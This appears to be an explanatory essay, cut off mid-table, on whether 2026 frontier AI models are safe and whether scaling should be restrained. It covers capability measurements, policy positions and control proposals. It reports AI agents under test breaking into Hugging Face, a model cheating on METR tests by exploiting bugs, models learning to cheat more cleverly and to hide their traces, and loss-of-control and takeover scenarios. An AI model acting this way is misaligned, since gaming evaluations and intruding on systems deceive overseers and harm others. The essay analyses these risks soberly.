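# Are today's frontier AI models safe enough, and should scaling stop with them?

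## The question and the background it needs

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In December 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. People use them to write software, do research and handle office work, increasingly as agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. These models are already on sale, and the open question is whether anyone should build stronger ones, and if so, how fast and on what terms.

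That decision is narrower than "stopping AI". Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. This follows from how companies make and run these models. She also forecasts, more debatably, that today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy, because users have barely begun to exploit them.

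### From training to use

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns from a vast body of data. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would be slightly better next time. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it took.

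Post-training adds skills and shapes behaviour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker or rater scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scaling means putting more computation, data and research into any stage of training, not only pretraining. The research institute Epoch AI finds that the best models began to improve about 90% faster in April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned towards reinforcement learning and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

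Releasing a model is a separate decision from training it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic released one underlying model under two names in November 2026. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to every paying subscriber, while Mythos 5.2 is available by application to organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine. Outside evaluators, including the AI Security Institute, tested the model before its release.

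A model's parameters stay fixed after training. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference, which needs chips and electricity but no further training. A pause usually means a halt to training more capable models, so it would leave existing ones in service. People could still get new results from those models with better tools and more computing time. In one Anthropic experiment, for example, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working prototype operating system.

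### Two claims that people run together

The claim that today's models are acceptably safe is about existing models, with their present abilities, safeguards and users. A further claim, that scaling therefore needs no restraint, is about models that nobody has tested yet. Restraint here means any rule or voluntary decision that stops or slows the building of more capable models.

An argument from the safety of today's models to continued scaling needs a premise about the next models. The premise could be that danger grows very little with capability, that safeguards improve at least as fast as the abilities they have to contain, or that faults first appear in small, recoverable forms that developers can fix in time. It could also be that someone less careful will build the next models anyway, so restraint by careful developers would make matters worse. Serious people defend each of these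 premises, but none of them follows from the good behaviour of Claude Fable 5.2.

Another reason to distrust the step is that part of a model's safety record can come from what the model is unable to do. A model that cannot plan a long intrusion into a computer network is safe in that respect whatever its inclinations, and scaling removes this kind of safety. Developers acknowledge this when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards or a halt are required. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. So by OpenAI's own assessment, a safety verdict on the previous Astra would not have settled whether this one is safe.

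Judging today's models unsafe also doesn't settle whether scaling should stop. Someone who thinks they are unsafe might want tighter limits on their use and still expect stronger models to be easier to control. So the two questions need separate answers.

### Four positions

President Donald Trump is closest to the view that scaling needs no restraint. TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, reports that he stresses winning the AI race against China and has signed executive orders to limit state regulation. He prefers a voluntary partnership in which intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is also close to this view, but for a different reason. He thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, a worry that rules favouring a few large companies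 would increase.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would stop at what he calls Tool AI, systems that remain controllable instruments.

Many of the industry's leading figures want to continue scaling under certain conditions. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. A signatory could support developing these tools without thinking it was time to use them. Amodei made his own proposals in November, as did Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

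The precautionary position puts the burden of proof on AI developers. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TVW that the field is trying to build superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans across nearly all intellectual work) without knowing how to do so safely. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, wants a pause until security and alignment (the match between a system's aims and its developers' intentions) are much better.

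| Position | Are today's models acceptable? | Should anyone build stronger ones now? | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | Yes | Yes, at the pace developers choose | Donald Trump, Yann LeCun |
| Stop here | Yes, while they stay controllable | No | Anthony Aguirre |
| Continue on conditions | Broadly, with safeguards | Yes, but more slowly and subject to checks | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman |
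| Precaution | Nobody has shown that they are | No, until builders can show it is safe | Aaron Scher, Paul Christiano |

The table simplifies people's views. Scher and Christiano talk mostly about the next systems, so their place in it depends mainly on their answers to the second question. Someone who supports conditions but concludes that no developer currently meets them will, for now, want the same thing as Christiano.

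### Three kinds of risk

People in different rows often have different dangers in mind. The most familiar is misuse, where the system does what its user asks and the user means harm. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, wrote that frontier agents can now find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software, which could enable large-scale cyberattacks if safeguards are missing. Biological and chemical weapons raise the same worry. Developers respond by training models to refuse harmful requests and by restricting access to the least guarded versions. Neither measure works well for an open-weight model, because anyone with the hardware can alter its published parameters.

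Loss of control is a different failure, in which a system pursues something its operators did not want and they cannot direct, correct or stop it, or cannot tell that they need to. Incidents in 2026 have given this worry concrete support, above all in July, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the underlying tendency as putting good evaluation scores ahead of the designers' wishes. In the extreme version, loss of control comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models, which then do the same, until the result is a superintelligence that nobody can overrule.

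The remaining kind of risk doesn't require a malicious user or an AI system that disobeys instructions. AI could displace workers faster than economies adjust, or give decisive power to whichever company or government controls the best systems. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, wrote in his comment on the July statement that AI may be progressing faster than society is ready for. LeCun fears that whoever controls AI will control what people read and hear.

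Restraint on scaling would affect these risks differently. It would give researchers more time to prevent loss of control and institutions more time to adapt. It would do much less about the misuse of models already on sale, and it could make concentration of power worse, either by protecting the leading companies or by creating an authority strong enough to police everyone else. People's views of restraint therefore depend a good deal on which risk they rank first.

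### How fast the models are improving

The missing premise about the next models matters more if those models will be much stronger and will arrive soon. The best-known measure of speed is the 50% time horizon, which researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human needs, the curve has the form

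P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is *h*, the human time at which the model succeeds half the time.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long a model can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the human in the comparison is more like a new hire or freelancer than someone who knows the project. Unlike most jobs, the tasks are also self-contained and have answers a machine can check.

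Even with those limits, the growth is striking. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 2025 paper estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using the larger task suite of January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

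By then the suite had few tasks left that were hard enough to be informative. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. Choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that fixing one modelling mistake had reduced recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment so often that its score depended heavily on how the evaluators counted those attempts.

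On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

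The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes a broader sample. Epoch AI combines scores from many standard tests (benchmarks) into one scale, so models can still be compared after they max out any single test. A point on the scale has no meaning by itself, so the rate of increase is more informative than the score. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the reasoning training. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 174, according to a chart that the organisation Globaia draws from Epoch's data.

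Taken at face value, that is about seven months' growth at the earlier rate in roughly two months. It is too early to read much into it, because one jump is not a trend and Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, which can move old scores by a few points. A high score is also limited evidence of usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

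Data from inside the companies also suggest that AI agents' time horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate has doubled in well under a year, but the task length at which the agents succeed half the time is still a few hours at most. The gap is wider at 80% reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates horizons of about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while METR's benchmark gave 4 hours to a model from early 2026. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and insiders can finish up to ten times faster. That can't explain all of it,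 because Naam's estimates are more than thirty times shorter than the horizons he projects for current models.

The speed of AI research is the measure most relevant to recursive self-improvement. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's own index and a plausible overall range of 1.3 to 3. It also reports a very uncertain estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

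Outsiders cannot settle that disagreement, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most useful. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI published richer data two weeks later and, on a similar metric, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore a credible finding, but it covers only one company and few people can check it. METR's researchers saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the following 12 months, but they put little confidence in that conclusion, and their view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

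## The case that no restraint on scaling is needed

Faster progress in AI research is most alarming if better models quickly change the world outside the companies that build them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think those changes will come slowly. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is the most developed argument that society can stay in control of AI without drastic measures. Other opponents of restraint argue that harm should be stopped at the point where people use AI, that restraint sacrifices too much or empowers the wrong people, or that earlier alarms mostly proved unfounded. These arguments don't depend on one another, and some of them conflict.

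### No sudden leap

Narayanan and Kapoor call a technology "normal" if society absorbs it gradually and can keep control of it. Electricity and the internet both count, so a normal technology can still have major effects. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so high benchmark scores alone don't refute their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods, products and adoption advance at different speeds. New methods, such as a better language model, can arrive suddenly. Useful products take longer wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because developers have to learn from real use in small steps. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar learning loop. Adoption is slower still, because organisations have to change how they work.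 Factory owners saw little productivity gain from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they had redesigned whole factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, which would give governments time to notice problems and respond.

The economic half of this case has held up fairly well. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, a column from November 2026, notes that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts claiming to solve 377 open questions in mathematics, while the columnist's bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. Mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly, and the capabilities they can use are still modest.

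The other half concerns control. Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate pays too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They would prevent AI systems from gaining a great deal of power, whereas many safety researchers assume that very capable systems will gain it and so try to give them the right aims. Ordinary engineering already has methods for limiting a system's power. An operator can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it for unusual behaviour, install circuit breakers that halt it automatically, and make its actions reversible. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can help monitor the more capable ones. These methods don't require a person to approve every action, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers to demand them because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. But they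 say control is much easier if AI doesn't become superhumanly persuasive.

Cal Newport, also a computer scientist, reaches a similar view of the future for different reasons. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that scaling language models won't be nearly enough. LeCun similarly considers fears of a takeover overblown. Although Newport accepts a premise of the case against restraint, he doesn't conclude that the companies should be left alone. He considers OpenAI's experiments reckless and wants someone to intervene against both OpenAI and Anthropic.

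An obvious reply is that the delays in adoption hardly apply to AI research, because the companies that build the models are also their most eager users and don't have to persuade a bank or a hospital to reorganise. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about jobs but not what they say about risk. Thompson writes that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, predicts much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates AI research in the way it has already begun to automate mathematics.

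Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect that reliance to deepen gradually, with no single moment of takeoff. An August 2026 essay on their list *At a glance* reports that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That finding comes from two case studies and may not hold for later agents. The doubling in speed that METR found at Anthropic fits either view, because it could be an early stage of a runaway process or one more step in a long, steady one.

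The incidents of 2026 have partly changed Narayanan and Kapoor's views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September, they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a model, before deploying it widely. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI, with its uneven progress, could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

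They still think the incidents support their view that change is continuous, because the misbehaviour came to light while the agents were far from causing serious harm. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up, provided companies invest in research, turn known techniques into usable tools and reorganise so that staff adopt them. They even describe standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier". In slides for an earlier World Bank talk, Narayanan's answer on catastrophic risk was "We have work to do but we're on track." In their new essay, they write of an urgent need for technical and policy measures. So the leading theorists of gradual change no longer offer much support to anyone who thinks nothing needs doing, and they now disagree with the advocates of restraint mostly about what to do.

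### Guarding the places where people use AI

Gradual adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves, and argue instead that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

Their example is phishing. An attacker collects personal details from social media, picks a target, and asks a model for a persuasive email. Each step has innocent uses, and the plan that makes them harmful is in the attacker's own software, which the model can't access. A model has to write persuasive emails to be useful for marketing, so it will sometimes help a criminal. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message. The authors would handle biological risk similarly, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials.

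They develop the argument in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). On the early internet, worms spread from computer to computer and did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and issuing fixes faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have gained a lot from these tools because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The authors acknowledge that the transition was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

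They think limiting models is a worse approach than this. Nuclear non-proliferation worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. The core techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to enforce limits would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and a cheaper training method could still make those measures ineffective. The damage would then be worse if society had neglected its other defences in the meantime.

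Product liability is the other part of this approach. A company that has to pay for the harm its products do has a reason to make them safer, without a regulator telling it how. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and now chair of his council of science advisers, prefers liability to a system of official approval. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe chose liability in 2025 and that its strict rules start on 9 December 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a post of 15 September that companies are liable if their systems cause harm, and that they also face pressure from customers, who won't want agents that ignore their instructions (quoted in Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also sees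 little need for new regulation and considers safety more an engineering matter than a legal one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Another reason to look at use rather than training is that researchers are working on models that keep learning after release, whereas today's stay fixed. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* describes a 2025 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a small model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70% of them after it wrote its own training notes and updated itself with them. A test before release would show only what such a model could do when it was tested, and a rule based on the size of the training run might not cover it at all. The problem will become pressing when companies start to sell such models.

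These arguments make a good case for stronger defences and clear liability, but a weaker one against restraint on scaling. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the model had any customers. Defences around a product's customers don't protect against a developer's own experiments. Liability can cover those experiments, and Kapoor and Narayanan now want lawmakers to make that clear, but a court can only make a company pay what it has. In their 2025 essay, they concede that a very large developer might take civilisation down with it. The developer's later bankruptcy would not make up for that harm. Courts also have to trace harm to its cause. Kapoor and Narayanan note that this is fairly easy for car crashes but harder for social media, where researchers still dispute what the harm is and who caused it.

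Speed is a bigger difficulty. Resilience requires schools, hospitals, power companies and small public agencies to improve their defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government is bad at organising this. New models arrive every few months. If a hospital needs two years to replace vulnerable software, slower scaling would give it a better chance of finishing in time. They make a similar point when they say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They object to permanent government control over what companies may build and publish, but many of their objections would not apply to a temporary slowdown with a clear purpose and an end.

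### What restraint would cost

The simplest objection to restraint is that people would go without the benefits of stronger models. Narayanan and Kapoor give two precedents. Accidents at nuclear power plants do local damage, but the backlash against them severely limited a useful source of energy in many countries. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the government had prevailed, most people would never have known what they were missing. Supporters of scaling fear that restraint would likewise deprive people of medicines and scientific discoveries that stronger models might produce.

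This is in tension with the claim that AI changes the world slowly. If firms need decades to absorb a technology, they still have years of gains to extract from existing models, and waiting a year or two to train new ones would cost the economy little. Cures face a similar limit, because a better model can propose a drug but can't remove the time needed to test it on people. Delay matters more in fields where a model's output is itself the result. Mathematics is the clearest case, and the 722 manuscripts suggest how much a stronger model might add there. The argument against delay is stronger when it starts from such fields than from growth in general.

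The administration's main concern is China. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes Trump telling the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, wins. Sacks says of rules that would make companies wait for approval, "China's gonna win if we do this."

Chinese models have consistently been only a few months behind the best American ones, according to Mint's November column, so a long American pause that China didn't join would give up the lead. If AI spreads through the economy gradually, though, being three months ahead on models matters less than using them well, and the race for the best model is nearly a distraction. Trump's claim makes most sense if the leader can use its models to improve themselves and make its lead permanent. Thompson thinks this is possible, and says the first country to do it might gain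 a lasting advantage in global power. Narayanan and Kapoor think it unlikely, and anyone who expects it also has the strongest reason to worry about losing control. The Mint column is sceptical of a permanent lead because fast followers keep catching up.

### Who would gain from the rules

Opponents also fear that rules would protect the companies that already lead. Sacks has said so since at least October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which an industry turns its regulator to its own advantage. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan but useful record of his words, reports that in August he attacked plans for a body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

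Testing, paperwork and waiting cost roughly the same whether a company has a hundred customers or a hundred million. A large company can absorb those costs, and its experts will probably help to write the standards. A start-up may run out of money while it waits for approval. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes a related charge against technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe from it. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) doubts that the recent calls for self-restraint are much more than a performance, given how much money is going into AI.

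Sacks also fears government control of speech. In remarks from 7 November that appear in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicted that a federal AI department would hold back models until companies addressed its complaints about misinformation and "dissonant thought". An official who can refuse a licence has that leverage even if the law gives the licence a different purpose. Courts and narrow legal criteria can limit it, so the objection applies most strongly to a regulator with broad discretion.

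The worry about incumbents is a strong objection to rules that cover every model, including small and specialised ones. It is much weaker against a rule for the few most powerful models, because a company that can pay to train one of those can pay for an audit. A company's motives also don't show whether its warnings are true, and opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in mid-September, and Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reported in October that Meta had caught up with the leaders. If the industry had slowed down when Amodei asked, Meta might still be behind.

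Sacks and Zuckerberg accept voluntary restraint but reject restraint that the government imposes or the industry requires of everyone. When Amodei and Altman called for pacing, Sacks told them to "go ahead". In the post, which Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* quotes, he said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it. He suspected that they wanted regulation in return. Zuckerberg said that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait. Later that month, The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) again reported his view that firms could pause development over safety concerns.

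If each company decides separately, one that slows down alone takes on all the disadvantages of doing so, while the danger from its competitors remains. Muse is also limited evidence, because Meta only delayed a release, and a company can hold back one model while it trains the next. Even within Meta, views differ somewhat. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said in September that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling", which fits Zuckerberg's line. By November he was warning that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he thinks a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to act in "meaningfully different" ways from its default path. Companies acting separately seem unlikely to bring that about.

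The administration's record is also mixed. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that worry about AI was "becoming a panic", and Trump has described AI's critics as "very negative forces". Yet in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national-security grounds. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, after what it says was about 90 minutes' warning. The White House resists safety rules that companies would know in advance, but it has abruptly used executive power to restrict models already on sale. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, that is a more extraordinary intervention than a law would be, because it bypasses the normal process of government.

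Its position may not last. Democrats won Congress in November and plan bills on independent safety testing and liability. Before the election, senators from both parties were negotiating a law that would let the government block unsafe models, with a right of appeal to the federal courts.

### The argument from experience

Many people who have never read Narayanan and Kapoor are persuaded by the simpler argument that experts keep warning of disaster from AI and it keeps not happening. Sinha counts at least one wave of alarm a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on "giant AI experiments", though he thinks that panic and hype both rest on bad metaphors. In May 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of repeatedly turning legitimate concerns, including biological weapons, into sensational headlines. On this view, society managed the earlier models that companies called dangerous, and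 it will manage the next one too.

This argument has some merit. A forecaster who wrongly predicts disaster every year should lose some credibility, and a record of successful repairs is evidence that developers can fix problems. But this history is a guide to the next model only if that model shares whatever kept earlier ones manageable.

Even with that assumption, the record is short. Suppose that *n* generations of models have passed without a catastrophe, that each carried the same unknown risk, and that nothing else is known about that risk. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, then puts the probability of a catastrophe in the next generation at

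1 / (*n* + 2)

Ten uneventful generations would leave a risk of about 8%. Much else is known about AI models, and a sensible starting estimate might be far lower, so this figure is not a forecast. But the calculation shows that a lower estimate has to come from knowing how the models work and what controls them, because a handful of uneventful releases is too little evidence to justify one.

So it matters why the earlier models did so little harm, and people who are relaxed about today's models disagree about the reason. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks today's models are very capable and has argued that general intelligence may already be here. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he tells Mounk that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" about as worrying as an alien landing. If he is right that capable systems can be safe, the record of today's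 models is some evidence about how safe the next ones will be.

Others think today's models are too unreliable to be a serious threat. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between what agents can do at their best and what they do reliably protects people from an AI takeover for now. He adds that the gap won't last forever. Developers are working hard to close it because customers want reliable products. Scaling would remove this protection, as it would any safety that comes from inability. Newport's argument would hold for longer, since he thinks scaled-up language models will never be capable enough to threaten humanity, but it depends on that technical forecast, and the safety record adds little support.

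Abrupt gains in ability directly test the assumption that the next model will resemble the last. Cybersecurity is the most important example. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical of sudden change, say they underestimated how fast AI could improve at it. A commenter on Newport's essay claims, without giving a source, that the best models could score no more than 2% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Epoch AI's broad index grew at close to its usual rate over the same period, so if the claim is even roughly right, a steady average can hide a sudden jump in one skill. If that skill is dangerous, experience with the previous model is a poor guide to the safety of the next.

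A puzzle test doesn't measure danger, and a jump in ability need not bring a jump in harm. So the argument from experience can be made in a better form, close to what Kapoor and Narayanan now defend: new models will sometimes do alarming things, but the first failures will be small and visible, and public anger will push companies to fix them before worse ones follow. The reaction to this year's incidents was fierce even though the damage was limited, which is some evidence for this view.

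Christiano reads the Hugging Face attack differently. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that the main things missing were any tendency to treat humans as obstacles and the ambition to seize full control. He also says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If so, fixing one failure can make the next one harder to see, and the better version of the argument depends on failures staying visible. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence that failures do stay visible is that the agents were bad at hiding their traces, but more capable models could learn to hide them better.

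## The case for stopping at controllable systems

If stronger models could hide their failures better, one response is to stay with models whose failures people can still notice and correct. People who take this view often like today's AI. They want scientists, doctors and programmers to make full use of it and developers to keep making it more reliable. But they oppose building anything much more powerful while nobody knows how to control it.

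### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. People can control the current systems.
2. Those systems can deliver most of what people want from AI.
3. People may be unable to control much stronger ones.

So developers should keep and improve the current systems, and build nothing stronger until they can show that people would control it.

The fullest defence of the argument is by Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*. In its chapter *Engineering the future*, he wrote in March 2025 that the training methods that teach chatbots to behave work surprisingly well, although people can get round them with modest effort. He thinks current models are in a sweet spot, clever enough to understand what people want but not clever enough to plan elaborate deceptions. Eighteen months later, some people inside the companies still held a similar view. According to the Center for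 AI Safety's *AISN #81*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks the risk from current models is low. But he puts the risk of extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, and his concern is recursive self-improvement.

Aguirre's sweet spot depends partly on what models can't do, so developers could lose it by improving a model's planning, even without training a larger one.

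Aguirre expects people to lose "surprisingly little" of AI's benefits by stopping, because tools can help the world's scientists instead of replacing them. He admits that cures for disease would take longer and calls this a real drawback. But he still thinks waiting is better, because people could build stronger systems later if someone learned to make them safe, but they couldn't undo a loss of control.

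The premise about stronger systems is only that people *may* be unable to control them, but Aguirre goes much further. He asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. He also compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors, citing Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many ways to respond as the system it controls has ways to vary.

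The law is less decisive than it sounds, because an operator can reduce the number of things a system is able to do as well as add controls. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such limits, and Aguirre's own proposal includes them. Aguirre concedes that autonomous AI at the level of a human expert might be manageable, as clever people mostly are. But he doubts that developers would stay at that level, because competition and the systems' own research would carry them past it. So his case for stopping early depends heavily on a runaway process that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unlikely. Someone who doubts that process would occur could accept the third premise about superintelligence and still see no reason to stop this year.

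Aguirre argues that the decision whether to stop should come before training rather than before release, because a company that has spent a fortune on a model will be under great pressure to use it. Even if the company hesitates, thieves may steal the model.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

AGI usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", but people disagree about what that means. Aguirre uses the letters for three separate properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks), and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). A system can have a lot of one and little of the others.

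He thinks the danger is greatest when a system has all three, because people have a way to stay in charge of a system that lacks one of them. A self-driving car acts alone, but it can only drive. A chess program may find a move that no human foresaw, but it can only play chess. A brilliant general model that only answers questions leaves a person to decide whether to act. A limited personal assistant may act on its own across many kinds of task, but its users know enough to catch its mistakes.

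A system strong in all three properties has none of these gaps. It can draw on any field it needs to pursue a goal, and work at a level where people struggle to check the results. Until now only humans have had that combination, so such a system could replace workers entirely and take over AI research.

Aguirre thinks people could lose control of AI systems without the systems rebelling. A chief executive whose rivals use such systems will feel obliged to use one too. Its advice will usually be good, but the executive will understand less and less of the reasoning behind it, and will eventually do nothing but approve its recommendations.

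Aguirre uses the three properties to define tiers of regulation. The table applies these tiers to AlphaFold (a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes), two generations of chatbots, and a coding agent that works unattended for days. He classifies AlphaFold and GPT-4 himself, and the other two rows follow from his criteria.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Before training | Before release |
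|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | Nothing | Depends on the use; possibly a safety case |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | Weak | Strong | Weak | Nothing | Depends on the use; possibly a safety case |
| A 2026 frontier model that only chats | Weak, if nobody can easily make it an agent | Strong | Strong | Registration with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits |
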